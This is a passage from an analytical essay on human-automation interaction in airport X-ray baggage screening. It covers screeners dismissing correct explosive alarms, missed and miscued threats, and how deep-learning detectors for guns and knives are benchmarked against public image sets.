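If every alarm had led to a search, and screeners had treated the other bags in the same way, the machine's 75% would have counted in full:

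joint hit rate = .75 + .25 × .18 = .80 (rounded)

The same method gives the needless searches. Screeners upheld 8% of false alarms and rejected 3% of the harmless bags that had no alarm, which makes a joint false-alarm rate of about 3%. Searching every alarmed bag would have raised it to about 12%. Applied to both groups, the calculation gives:

| | Electronics in a tray | Electronics in the bag |
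|---|---|---|
| Bombs sent to search, alarms resolved on screen | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs sent to search, every alarm searched | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images sent to search, alarms resolved on screen | 9% | 3% |
| Harmless images sent to search, every alarm searched | 17% | 12% |

When bags contained electronics, letting screeners overrule the machine reduced the detection rate by 41 percentage points and the rate of needless searches by about 8 points. In the test, screeners cleared about five false alarms for every correct alarm they dismissed. If they behaved the same way at a checkpoint where 1.5% of bags held simulated explosives, they would clear about 13 false alarms for every correct alarm they dismissed.

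The tray group did detect more bombs than the group without a machine. Letting screeners resolve alarms was therefore better than giving them no alarms, but it also nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. By the calculation above, only about one in eight of the harmless trays that screeners rejected had an alarm, so most of these needless rejections did not come from the machine's false alarms. No group inspected bags without the machine while the electronics were still inside, so the experiment can't show how much the machine helped with the harder images.

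### Matching the share of correct alarms

Screeners may dismiss correct alarms because of probability matching, a habit people fall back on when they are unsure. People who are told that 80% of alarms are correct respond to about 80% of them. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of subjects did this, while about 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

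Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell correct alarms from false ones. If a share q of the alarms is correct, and a person upholds the same share at random, that person will be right about

q² + (1 − q)²

of the alarms. With q at .3, this comes to 58%. Ignoring every alarm would be right 70% of the time, and upholding every alarm would be right only 30% of the time but would miss nothing the machine had marked. Someone who matches gets neither the best score nor the best protection, and dismisses seven in ten correct alarms.

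Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019) suggested in *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, the conference version of the 2020 study, that screeners match probabilities, especially with difficult targets. Screeners as a whole were clearly not choosing at random, but a screener might judge the easy alarms by looking and guess at the rest.

Experiments with students support this combination. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which 256 participants responded to alarms while doing other tasks. They varied how common the critical events were to create alarm systems with PPVs of .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9. In the first experiment, participants could not check alarms, and at PPVs of .5 and below most adopted one of two strategies that left many alarms unanswered. In the second,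 participants could check an alarm against the underlying data, which took time from another task, and the cry-wolf effect shrank greatly. It shrank whether checking took much effort or little, but the workload from other tasks made a difference.

A screener can check an alarm on an IED against the wires, power source and other parts visible in the image. With a bare explosive, the image doesn't settle the question, so the screener is closer to the students in the first experiment. The real check is a secondary search, which screeners can order by rejecting the bag, but the Swiss simulator gave them no result when they did. They chose between "OK" and "NOT OK", which amounts to giving a verdict on the bag. Some might have rejected more bags if they had thought of "NOT OK" as a way to find out what was inside.

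### Confidence and trust

Hügli and colleagues also asked screeners how confident they were, and confidence was high for IEDs and lower for bare explosives. According to the research they build on, people with little confidence in their own judgement should depend more on a reliable aid. The machine did help screeners more with bare explosives than with IEDs, but screeners also dismissed more of its alarms for bare explosives.

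So low confidence alone is a weak explanation, because a screener who doubts his or her own eye has a reason to accept the machine's alarm. Confidence and compliance probably both depend on what the screener can see. CASRA interprets the IED results this way, arguing that screeners upheld those alarms more often because they could detect the bombs without help and felt sure of them.

Distrust, the explanation suggested by the story of the boy who cried wolf, fits the results even less well. Fifty-nine of the screeners who used the machine filled in a questionnaire in 2022 about how far they trusted it. Their trust was not reliably related to how many correct alarms they upheld. More trusting screeners tended to uphold slightly fewer (a correlation of −.22), which is the opposite of what distrust would predict.

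In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners rated their trust in the machine at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They still found 90–93% of the IEDs, while the machine marked 75%. To reach 90%, they must have accepted at least 87% of its correct alarms, even if they found every IED it missed.

If screeners learn to dismiss alarms by seeing false ones, they should also dismiss more correct alarms as the false ones accumulate. The 2022 test had two blocks of 192 images with a break between them, but the published analysis pools the blocks, so it does not show whether screeners dismissed more correct alarms in the second. Comparing the blocks could still miss an effect that screeners had already learned at work, where some may have seen thousands of false alarms.

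### Material that screeners cannot judge by eye

The best evidence about the cause comes from comparisons in which the machine stays the same. In the 2020 comparison, screeners upheld more alarms on IEDs than on bare explosives, using the same machine in the same session. They couldn't know before looking which kind of explosive had triggered an alarm, so the positive predictive value (PPV) and their memory of earlier false alarms were the same in both cases. Only the image differed, which suggests that screeners dismiss some correct alarms because the explosive is hard to recognize in the image. The 2022 comparison between trays and bags supports this conclusion with a different source of difficulty.

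The 2025 experiment is a useful contrast, but it can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the alarm's reliability. Its IEDs were recognisable, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct (a PPV of .6), so screeners could more easily see the threat in the image and also had more reason to believe the alarm.

It is harder to say what a difficult image does to a screener. One possibility is that correct and false alarms look more alike. Another is that the screener can still tell them apart as well as before but demands more evidence before rejecting a bag. Applying the earlier formulas to the 2022 alarms gives conflicting answers:

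| Measure, alarmed images only | Electronics in a tray | Electronics in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| dₐ with a slope of 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Measured by d′, screeners in the two groups were equally able to tell correct alarms from false ones, and those inspecting bags were just more reluctant to reject them. Measured by dₐ, which Sterchi and colleagues found more dependable for baggage images, the screeners inspecting bags were less able to tell correct alarms from false ones. Both measurements are rough because they come from group averages. If dₐ is the better guide, training screeners to reject bags more readily would recover some of the lost detection, but would cause more needless searches than d′ suggests.

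A fixed procedure for examining alarms might help screeners get more information from the image. The protocol that Hättenschwiler and colleagues tested on hold baggage raised d′, but the targets were IEDs, which have parts that a protocol can direct screeners to look for. A protocol can help much less when the marked object is a uniform block of organic material.

### Counting a missed bomb like a needless search

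Screeners may also have dismissed alarms because they were trying to be right as often as possible, which means treating a missed bomb as no worse than rejecting a harmless bag. In the test, they judged whether each image contained a threat, and neither error had any consequence.

Meyer and Kuchar provide the means to test this. With 34 false alarms to 12 correct ones, a screener who counts the errors equally should uphold an alarm only if the image itself is at least 2.8 times as likely to come from a bag with a bomb as from a harmless one. The threshold that screeners actually used follows from the shares of correct and false alarms they upheld:

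ln β = −½ [z(H)² − z(FA)²]

Here H and FA are the shares of correct and false alarms that screeners upheld. β is 2.7 for electronics in the bag and 1.8 for electronics in trays. The bag group therefore acted almost exactly as if a missed bomb were no worse than a needless search, and the tray group as if it were one and a half times as bad. If the bell curve for bombs is twice as wide as the one for harmless bags (a slope of 0.5), a missed bomb becomes about twice as bad as a needless search for the bag group and three times as bad for the tray group.

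Hardly anyone would defend those weights for real bombs. With a d′ of 1.3, a screener who considered a miss ten times as bad as a needless search should have upheld about 95% of the correct alarms and 62% of the false ones. A screener who considered a miss a hundred times as bad should have upheld practically all the correct alarms and 98% of the false ones, which is nearly the same as searching every alarmed bag.

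This doesn't prove that screeners weighed the consequences of their decisions, since the same choices could come from matching or from a habit of rejecting only what looks like a bomb. But it gives supporters of on-screen resolution a fair reply to the experiments. Screeners who are held accountable for missing covert tests at work might set a lower threshold for rejecting bags than they did in the simulator. The experiments also give some support to the opposite expectation, that screeners would reject fewer bags at work, because a checkpoint has a queue and rejecting a bag in the simulator delayed nobody.

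### Binding instructions when the PPV is below .5

The positive predictive value of alarms at working checkpoints is nearly always below .5, and CASRA's advice for that case amounts to searching every bag that triggers an alarm. The .5 threshold is harder to defend than this advice.

At a PPV of .5, an alarm is as likely to be correct as false. If a missed explosive and a needless search were equally bad, a screener who learned nothing from the image should uphold every alarm when the PPV is above .5 and ignore every alarm when it is below. CASRA recommends searching every alarmed bag when the PPV is below .5. This makes sense only because a missed explosive is much worse than a needless search, which also means that .5 has no special importance. By Meyer and Kuchar's rule, the right response depends on how bad each error is as well as on the PPV.

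The researchers presumably chose .5 because they expect people to start dismissing too many alarms below it. There is little evidence that behavior changes at that point. The 2020 experiment tested only PPVs of .3 and .5, and screeners at .5 still found fewer bare explosives than the machine marked. Manzey and colleagues observed the cry-wolf effect both at .5 and below it. They also cite work by Getty and others in which people responded quickly at PPVs of .39 and above, and slowly only at .25. The Swiss experiments did not test how screeners resolve alarms on bare explosives at PPVs above .5, so there is no evidence yet of a PPV at which an airport could safely drop the instruction.

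An airport could also escape the condition by inserting more simulated explosives. With the 80/5 machine, raising their share from 1.5% to about 6% of bags would bring the PPV to .5, provided the machine marked the inserted images as it would real ones. The chance that an alarm on a passenger's own belongings meant a bomb would not change. The extra test images might still be useful if they made screeners readier to uphold alarms. Testing this would also help explain why screeners dismiss alarms. Probability matching predicts a large improvement, but it should be smaller if screeners dismiss alarms because they can't recognise the material.

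The rule also sets no minimum PPV. As the PPV falls, screeners must make more needless searches for each additional explosive found, but the instruction to search stays the same. A rule that weighed the harm of a miss against the burden of needless searches would set a maximum number of searches per explosive found, and an authority would have to state that number openly. Authorities may prefer not to, but they still make this decision when they use a threshold of .5, because ordering every search implies that a miss is bad enough to justify them all.

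The case for instructing screeners to follow the machine's alarms still holds where explosives are hard to recognise. Screeners in the 2022 experiment knew the machine's hit and false-alarm rates and still dismissed about half of its correct alarms, so information alone is not a substitute. If screeners with electronics in the bag had followed such an instruction for only four in five correct alarms, the joint hit rate would have been about 65% instead of 39%. CASRA cites earlier research for its claim that clear instructions help to avoid the cry-wolf effect, but these two experiments did not test that claim, because their screeners were free to overrule the machine. A third group, given the same images and told to reject every alarmed bag, would show how many alarms screeners dismiss despite the instruction.

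## What screeners miss when the machine is silent or marks the wrong place

Telling screeners to send every bag that raises an alarm to search does not help find a bomb that raises no alarm. It may not help find a knife either, if the alarm is for something else in the same bag. In both cases, someone has to check what the machine has not marked.

### Bombs that raised no alarm

In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues left four of the 16 bombs unmarked. Screeners cleared 60% of these when electronics were in a tray and 82% when electronics were in the bag. Researchers call it an omission error when a screener misses a threat that the machine also missed.

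Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too heavily on the machine. In their view, people stop checking a machine that rarely misses, and hard images worsen the problem because screeners can't see for themselves that it has missed something. They add that this reliance seems rational, since only four of the 338 images without an alarm contained a bomb.

The omission rates rest on only four bomb images. The average screener found between one and two of the four bombs with electronics in a tray, and fewer than one with electronics in the bag. The published margins of error, about six or seven percentage points either way, reflect differences between screeners and give little indication of how often screeners would miss other bombs. If one of the four was practically unrecognisable, that image alone accounts for 25 points of the omission rate. The images did differ a good deal,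 with screeners clearing 83% of the unmarked bombs in one half of the images and 60% in the other, although none had an alarm.

### Over-reliance or hard images

Over-reliance means clearing a bag because the machine gave no alarm, when the screener would have rejected it without the machine. It can't be measured by the omission rate alone, because a screener who doesn't recognise a bomb will clear the bag either way. The omission rate has to be compared with that of unaided screeners looking at the same four bombs. One group did inspect the trays without a machine, but the published results combine all 16 bombs. No unaided group inspected bags with electronics inside, so the 82% can't be compared with an unaided rate.

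Over-reliance looks doubtful as the main cause, because screeners in the experiment also cleared about half of the marked bombs. If they often can't recognise a bomb with a red frame around it, it isn't surprising that they miss most unmarked bombs.

The results for harmless images also suggest that the absence of an alarm did not make screeners readier to clear bags. The tray group rejected 9% of the harmless images that had no alarm, which is more than the unaided group did. The unaided group must have rejected about 5% of the same images, since the machine nearly doubled the false-alarm rate to roughly 9%.

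Screeners also still searched the images without alarms. Thirty-two of those images contained a gun or a knife, and screeners found these weapons as well with the machine as without it. But screeners may have searched for weapons and left explosives to the machine, a narrower kind of over-reliance that the experiment can't rule out.

The earlier formulas again give conflicting results for images without an alarm. The d′ values suggest that the two groups could tell bombs from harmless images about equally well (1.09 with trays, 0.97 with bags). The dₐ values, with a slope of 0.5, are 0.53 with trays and 0.03 with bags, which would mean that screeners inspecting bags could hardly tell bombs from harmless images. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only four bombs, but the dₐ values fit the view that the images were too hard.

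Screeners do much worse when there are electronics in the bag, even when they have no automated detection to rely on. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, tested 80 screeners in four groups, none with automated detection. Two groups saw laptops and bags separately, and two saw laptops inside the bags. Within each pair, one group had a single view and the other a moving sequence of five views. Leaving the laptop in the bag greatly reduced detection, and the moving images recovered only a little of the loss. Detection fell sharply for IEDs but hardly at all for guns.

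So one would expect missed bombs to increase from tray to bag even without over-reliance. Mendes and colleagues withheld the detection scores for security reasons, so we can't work out how much of the rise from 60% to 82% the scores would explain. Their screeners also had no time limit, whereas those in 2022 had 15 seconds.

The answer matters less for detection than one might think. Suppose that over-reliance caused the whole difference between trays and bags, and that without it screeners would have found 40% of the unmarked bombs in bags instead of 18%. The machine missed a quarter of the bombs, so the joint hit rate would have risen by

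.25 × (.40 − .18) = .055

or between five and six percentage points. Searching every alarmed bag would have raised it by 41 points.

To settle the question, the experiment would need to include an unaided group that sees electronics in the bag, and to rotate the red frames so that each bomb has a frame for some screeners and none for others. It would be over-reliance if screeners with a machine missed an unmarked bomb more often than unaided screeners missed the same bomb.

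### Alarms in the wrong place

A miscue is an alarm on a harmless part of a bag that has a threat elsewhere. Under on-screen alarm resolution, a screener can correctly decide that the marked object is not an explosive and then clear a bag that contains a knife.

Huegli and colleagues tested 112 screeners from one airport for their 2025 study of this problem. They excluded seven whose detection was unusually low and six who had not finished, which left 99. Each screener inspected 534 images of bags, of which 64 contained IEDs, 32 guns and 32 knives, so 24% of the images held a threat. In every group the machine marked 48 of the 64 IEDs and raised 32 false alarms, a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The groups differed only in where the false alarms fell:

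| Group | False alarms on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with guns | Miscues on bags with knives | Alarmed bags with a prohibited item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 48 of 80 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 80 of 80 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 of 80 |

The researchers told screeners the machine's hit and false-alarm rates and warned them that an alarm could be a miscue. Screeners then practised on 66 images with feedback. To reject a bag in the test, they had to click on the object they thought was a threat, and the rejection counted as a hit only if that object was the actual threat.

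Knife detection differed by about eight percentage points across the groups. It was best in the group without miscues and reliably worse in the other two. Guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, were less affected. The group with both kinds of error found fewer guns than the group with ordinary false alarms, but miscues alone made no reliable difference.

Screeners in the miscues-only group accepted wrong alarms less often than the other groups did, but still missed more knives than the group without miscues, so being fooled by the red frames does not fully explain the misses. They seem to have dealt with the marked object and then not searched the rest of the bag well enough. In other search tasks, too, finding one item makes people more likely to miss a second, especially if it looks different from the first.

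Screeners may instead have looked at the knife and failed to recognise it. Response times hardly differed between the groups, so they don't help to decide between the two explanations. Huegli and colleagues suggest tracking screeners' eye movements, which would show whether they ever looked at the knife.

### How much a miscue costs

The eight-point difference is an average over all 32 knives in a group, including those with no miscue in the same bag. If miscues affected only the images they appeared on, the loss on those images would be about 16 points in the miscues-only group, where 16 knives came with a miscue, and about 32 points in the mixed group, where only eight did.

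Oddly, half as many miscues did at least as much harm. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscues-only group learned to keep looking after a wrong alarm, because it always meant that there was a gun or knife somewhere else, whereas in the mixed group it often did not. This is plausible, but each group had only about 33 screeners, and the differences in knife detection were close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. I would treat the 16 and 32 points as rough guesses.

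Miscues hurt students' performance far more in an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), in which students used an automated aid to search greyscale images of baggage for knives. According to Huegli and colleagues, the aid helped when it marked the right place, particularly if it was reliable, but students missed most of the knives when it marked the wrong place.

Experience and colour images may account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the students' aid was meant to detect the same thing they were looking for. A student who trusts a knife detector has some reason to think that the frame shows where the knife is. A screener knows that an explosive detection system doesn't detect knives, so an alarm is no reason to stop looking for one. It is surprising that miscues did any harm under these conditions in the Swiss study. In studies cited by Huegli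 and colleagues, radiologists had similar trouble with aids that mark possible breast cancers, benefiting less when the aid marked the wrong place than when it marked the right one.

Miscues are much rarer at a checkpoint than in these experiments. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bags contain a knife, nearly all of them as part of a test, and that the machine is as likely to raise a false alarm on these bags as on any other. A machine with a 5% false-alarm rate would then produce five miscues, and one with a 20% rate would produce 20. With the losses estimated above, the effect on knife detection would be:

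| False-alarm rate | Knife bags with a miscue | Loss if a miscue costs 16 points | Loss if a miscue costs 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 of 100 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 20 of 100 | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |

Miscues are therefore a fair argument against on-screen resolution with older machines, but a rather weak one with CT. Dismissed correct alarms are a much stronger argument. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm where threats are rarer than in their test. If they are right, the actual losses are larger than those in the table.

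### Recognisable bombs and unrecognisable ones

Miscues didn't affect the detection of IEDs in the 2025 experiment, because none of the images with IEDs contained a miscue. The machine alone marked 75% of the IEDs. Screeners and machine together found 93% in the group with ordinary false alarms, 92% in the miscues-only group and 90% in the mixed group.

Screeners must therefore have found most of the bombs that the machine missed. Even if they upheld every correct alarm, a joint hit rate of 90% requires them to have found

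(.90 − .75) / .25 = .60

of the unmarked bombs, and if they dismissed any correct alarms the share must have been higher. For the other two groups the minimum is 68% and 72%. The same calculation works for the comparison of three machines in 2020, in which one machine marked only 21% of explosives and screeners still reached a joint hit rate of at least 79% for IEDs. They must have found at least 73% of the IEDs it missed.

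Earlier examples set this share at one half. With the 80/5 machine, which misses 30 of 150 simulated explosives, the experiments would imply:

| Experiment | Unmarked bombs that screeners found | Extra finds among 30 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, electronics in the bag | 18% | 5 |
| 2022, electronics in a tray | 40% | 12 |
| 2025, recognisable IEDs | At least 60% | At least 18 |
| 2020, recognisable IEDs | At least 73% | At least 22 |

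The most likely reason for the spread is that screeners could see the parts of the bombs in 2020 and 2025 but mostly couldn't in 2022. A human look therefore adds much only when a bomb's parts are recognisable. Mendes and colleagues also found that screeners working without a machine detected IEDs less well when the components were harder to make out.

The 2022 and 2025 experiments also differed in other ways. In 2025, 12% of the images contained an IED, compared with about 4% in 2022, and people report more targets when targets are common. The screeners in 2025 were on average 12 years older and may have been more experienced. The researchers also excluded the seven weakest performers in 2025, but excluded nobody for low detection in 2022. These differences could explain some of the gap between 18% and 60%, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

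None of the rows covers bare explosives, for which the share is probably low. Airports can't tell from a machine's overall hit rate which kind of explosive it mostly misses.

### Searching the bag or the whole image

Searching every alarmed bag, as the 2025 paper recommends, solves the problem of miscues only if the search covers the whole bag. A trace test alone could show that the marked object is harmless without finding the knife. The screener at the monitor therefore still needs to look for other threats after an alarm, even if the bag will be searched.

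Later in 2025, CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* drew different advice from the same experiment. It recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image whenever there is an alarm, and buying CT machines because they raise fewer false alarms. Its conclusion doesn't repeat the recommendation to search every alarmed bag. The two recommendations are compatible, but an airport that followed only the newsletter could still let screeners clear alarms, which would leave the larger problem of screeners dismissing correct ones.

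The experiment tested neither remedy, since no group was told to inspect the whole image and every group resolved alarms on screen. An instruction might not be enough, because the screeners already knew that an alarm could be a miscue and had practised with feedback.

An experiment with 120 students gives another reason for doubt. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues explained to half of them why their automated aid might mark harmless objects. The explanation didn't improve detection, and these students took longer to report a threat, averaging 1.59 seconds compared with 1.37 for the others. But understanding why a machine fails is different from having a rule about what to do next, such as "Check the rest of the bag before you decide", which a supervisor can at least train and observe.

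The rule would also take little time to follow. If inspecting the rest of the image took six extra seconds per alarm, the 80/5 machine's 613 alarms in 10,000 bags would add about an hour of work, and the 86/20 machine's 2,099 alarms would add three and a half hours.

Designers could instead try to avoid miscues by removing the frame, so that the machine reports only that a bag is suspicious and the screener has to search all of it. This would lose some of the benefit of every correct alarm to prevent a fairly rare mistake. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared two aids in a luggage-screening task, one that drew a green circle around the possible target and one that drew a green border around the whole image. Participants made better use of the circle, and a more reliable aid helped them much more with the circle than with the border.

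## Automated detection of guns and knives

A screener judging an explosive alarm may overlook a knife elsewhere in the bag. An automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) is designed to detect the knife, and screeners can usually check its alarms by eye, which is rarely possible with a bare explosive. The software's accuracy at checkpoints is harder to establish, because most published figures come from image collections that differ considerably from the bags screened there.

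### Recognising shapes instead of materials

Explosive detection software mainly estimates what an object is made of. Knowing the material would be little use for finding knives, because passengers carry plenty of harmless steel. An APIDS therefore relies mostly on shape, and partly on the colours the scanner gives to different materials.

Mader wrote in *Automatic Object Recognition in Aviation Security*, a Smiths Detection white paper from about 2020, that recognition by shape was not yet reliable enough for substances such as explosives, which have no consistent form. A scanner therefore needs both shape-recognition and explosive-detection software, and each produces its own false alarms.

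Early researchers hand-designed the visual features their programs looked for, such as particular edges and textures. *Balanced X-ray Security Dataset and Enhanced YOLO for Contraband Detection* credits Akçay and colleagues with introducing convolutional neural networks to the field in 2016. These networks learn useful features from many examples, an approach called deep learning. CASRA found in its 2023 survey that commercial products usually use deep learning.

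### From labelled images to an alarm

A detection network learns from X-ray images in which people have drawn a box around each gun or knife and labelled it. Images of harmless bags are plentiful, but someone has to pack and scan real weapons to get images of them. Some manufacturers save work by merging pictures of weapons into images of harmless bags. The network may then learn to detect traces of the merging instead of the weapon.

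The network passes each image through many layers of small filters. The first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into larger patterns such as a barrel or a blade. The network then proposes its own boxes. During training, a program repeatedly measures how far these are from the boxes people drew and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error.

All the manufacturers in CASRA's survey ruled out filters that keep learning at the checkpoint, partly because nearly every bag is harmless, so the software might learn never to raise an alarm. They improve the software in the laboratory instead and send out updates once any necessary recertification is complete.

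For each new bag, the network produces a list of candidate boxes, each with a category, such as "knife", and a score between 0 and 1. The software removes duplicates and discards every box whose score is below a threshold. If any box remains, the system raises an alarm and the screener sees a coloured frame. With a lower threshold, the system finds more weapons but raises more false alarms, as it does with explosives.

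Networks differ in how they produce the boxes. Faster R-CNN, which Smiths Detection and Duke University adapted for a checkpoint scanner, first picks out regions that might contain something and then classifies them. The YOLO family is quicker because it does both in a single pass. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, since most products in CASRA's survey took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per bag.

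Most products hide the score from the screener by default, so an alarm that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed it easily. Many also hide the category. Showing these details can cause problems too, because the category can be wrong even when the box is in the right place. In Zhou's experiment, Tsinghua students did worse with a graded alarm than with a simple one when the machine was 90% accurate.

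### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its boxes with those people drew. A box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps the human-drawn box enough. Researchers measure this overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 is the usual minimum.

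Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the weapons that it found:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn

recall = correct boxes / all weapons present

Both depend on the threshold. Average precision (AP) summarises how precision changes as the threshold falls. Suppose, with invented scores, that a test set contains four knives and a detector proposes five boxes:

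| Score | Correct? | Precision down to this score | Recall down to this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| .90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| .70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| .60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| .30 | No | 60% | 75% |

In its simplest form, AP adds up the precision at each correct box and divides by the number of knives. The fourth knife was never found, so it contributes nothing:

AP = (1 + 1 + .75 + 0) / 4 = .69

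Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object categories. For mAP@50, a predicted box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. The stricter mAP@50:95 is an average over ten minimum IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95. At a checkpoint, mAP@50 is usually more relevant, because a box that fits loosely around a knife is good enough to direct a search.

None of these numbers is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags on which the system alarms. Adding a million harmless bags with no boxes drawn on them would not change any figure in the table. The two false boxes might be the only false alarms in a million bags, or both might be on bags that contained a knife, in which case no harmless bag triggered an alarm.

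Precision is similar to the positive predictive value used for explosive alarms, but it is calculated from boxes rather than bags. Both depend heavily on how many bags contain a threat.

### Scores on public images

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a detector, YOLO11-ORS, to handle overlapping objects and cluttered backgrounds. On SIXray, a large public collection of images from subway stations, it reached a mAP@50 of 94.1% and a stricter mAP@50:95 of 72.7%. The network is small and processes 156 images a second, so an airport would not need expensive computers to run a similar one.

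A detector could score 94.1% by finding nearly all weapons with some false boxes, or by finding somewhat fewer with hardly any false boxes, so the score is not the share of weapons the network finds. An airport also can't use it to predict queues, because that requires the false-alarm rate.

Bombs are much harder for such networks. Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection in X-ray Security Imaging*, published 17,360 images from a single scanner, some with inert imitation bombs and some without. They trained 11 existing networks on 12,224 of the images and tested them on the other 5,136. A network had to locate electronic devices, locate explosives of any type, or tell five types of bomb apart. The table gives the highest and lowest of the 11 results for each task:

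| Task | Best mAP@50:95 | Same network, mAP@50 | Worst mAP@50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find electronic devices | 69.0% | 72.0% | 49.6% |
| Find any explosive | 48.9% | 67.6% | 13.1% |
| Identify the type of bomb | 43.5% | 61.2% | 11.7% |

Grounding DINO, a large network that its developers first trained on ordinary photographs and text, had the best result in every row. Faster R-CNN reached only 14.9% at finding any explosive. Recall alone can make a detector look better than it is. RTMDet had the highest average recall for electronic devices, at 92.2%, but its mAP@50:95 was only 61.3%. Takele and colleagues attribute the difference to imprecise boxes and false positives.

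These results are not a fair test of explosive detection systems, because Takele and colleagues had only the coloured pictures that the scanner displays, without the raw measurements that certified software uses to estimate density and atomic number. But they suggest that an APIDS built on the kind of network that does well with guns and knives could not yet be relied on to recognise the components of bombs that explosive detection misses, though a manufacturer with more data might do better.

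Comparable figures for CT are hard to find. The well-known public collections consist of flat images, and at the time of Mader's white paper, even the algorithms running on CT scanners worked on flat images. Imperial College London's *Project: Baggage Screening* describes two newer approaches. One treats a CT scan as a set of views from different angles, and the other processes the whole three-dimensional volume. The researchers also use self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images, which would help with the shortage of labelled examples.

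### Why the scores don't carry over to a checkpoint

A network trained on one scanner learns that scanner's colours, sharpness and noise along with the shapes of weapons. It may miss the same knife on another scanner because the image looks too different. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) explains that each manufacturer of CT scanners chooses its own colours and opacity for materials, so the same scan can look quite different on two systems.

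Most manufacturers in the 2023 survey said their software needed no special calibration after installation. CASRA took this to mean that the software works despite small differences between machines of the same model. This doesn't show that it would work on a different model, and under the current approach each combination of software and scanner model needs its own certification. The network that scored low on imitation bombs was tested on the scanner it was trained on, and it would probably score even lower on another.

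Clutter makes detection harder for software as well as for people. When objects overlap in a flat image, their outlines run together and the network can use less of each shape to identify them. Manufacturers told CASRA that a second view reduces the problem and CT reduces it further, although CT images have a lower resolution. *CRaFT-XDet* (November 2026) describes a detector of the same name aimed at this problem, and calls reliable detection under severe clutter, overlap and differences between scanners an open challenge.

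The third difference is the share of bags that contain a threat, and public collections vary enormously here. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) describes OPIXray, in which every one of the 8,885 images contains a prohibited item. According to *Prohibited Items Segmentation via Occlusion-aware Bilayer Modeling* (2025), the share is 47,677 of 124,486 images in PIDray, or 38%, and only 0.84% in SIXray. Suppose that one detector finds 90% of prohibited items and alarms on 5% of harmless bags. Counted by bag, 10,000 images with each of these shares would give:

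| Share of bags with a prohibited item | Correct alarms | False alarms on harmless bags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in OPIXray | 9,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 38%, as in PIDray | 3,420 | 310 | 92% |
| 0.84%, as in SIXray | 76 | 496 | 13% |

The detector performs equally well in all three rows, and only the share of harmless bags changes. A researcher who tested it only on bags with prohibited items would not see the false alarms on harmless bags, and an airport that relied on the published score when buying it would not know to expect them.

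SIXray's share of images with prohibited items is the closest to that of a working checkpoint, where tests raise the share to about 2–4%. But a score on SIXray reflects that share only if the test includes the harmless images, which make up more than 99% of the collection. A test that uses only the images with prohibited items belongs in the first row of the table.

### Manufacturers' claims and official tests

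In CASRA's survey, manufacturers quoted false-alarm rates that ranged from almost zero to 10% and averaged below 5%, and detection rates mostly above 80%. CASRA warns that the detection rates can't be compared, because each manufacturer used its own prohibited items.

Mader's white paper, although it comes from a company that sells the software, warns that quoted detection rates are often based on very simple test sets or on objects already used in training, and that rates in the field "can differ significantly". A network tested on the same knives it was trained on may detect them only because it has memorised them.

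The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) summarises an independent assessment of the technology. The assessment found that outsiders have so far had difficulty verifying manufacturers' claims, and that a shortage of training images limits the software, particularly for gun parts, which screeners rarely encounter. It proposes a shared European library of images for training and testing. Keeping part of that library secret from developers would also prevent the problem that Mader describes.

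Official tests have led to approvals, but few of their results are public. The Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator approved SeeTrue's software for the Analogic ConneCT CT scanner after tests at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software*. Such an approval, like a pass in the European evaluation, shows that a product met a standard but not by how much it exceeded it.

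Data from Canada may be more useful. In December 2025, CATSA began collecting data from an APIDS on a multi-view scanner at Toronto Pearson, using real passengers' bags. By June 2026, it was reviewing the data to assess detection and false alarms. Real bags are the best source for the false-alarm rate, provided that someone determines which alarms were false. They provide little information about detection unless the airport also inserts known threats.

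It is also unclear whether the software is better than a screener. Smiths told CASRA that its detection rates were high and "at least comparable to human operators". Takele and colleagues cite a recall of 80–90% for manual screening, which is about what manufacturers report for their software. But the two figures come from different images and objects, and comparing them also requires knowing how many harmless bags the screeners and the software would each stop.

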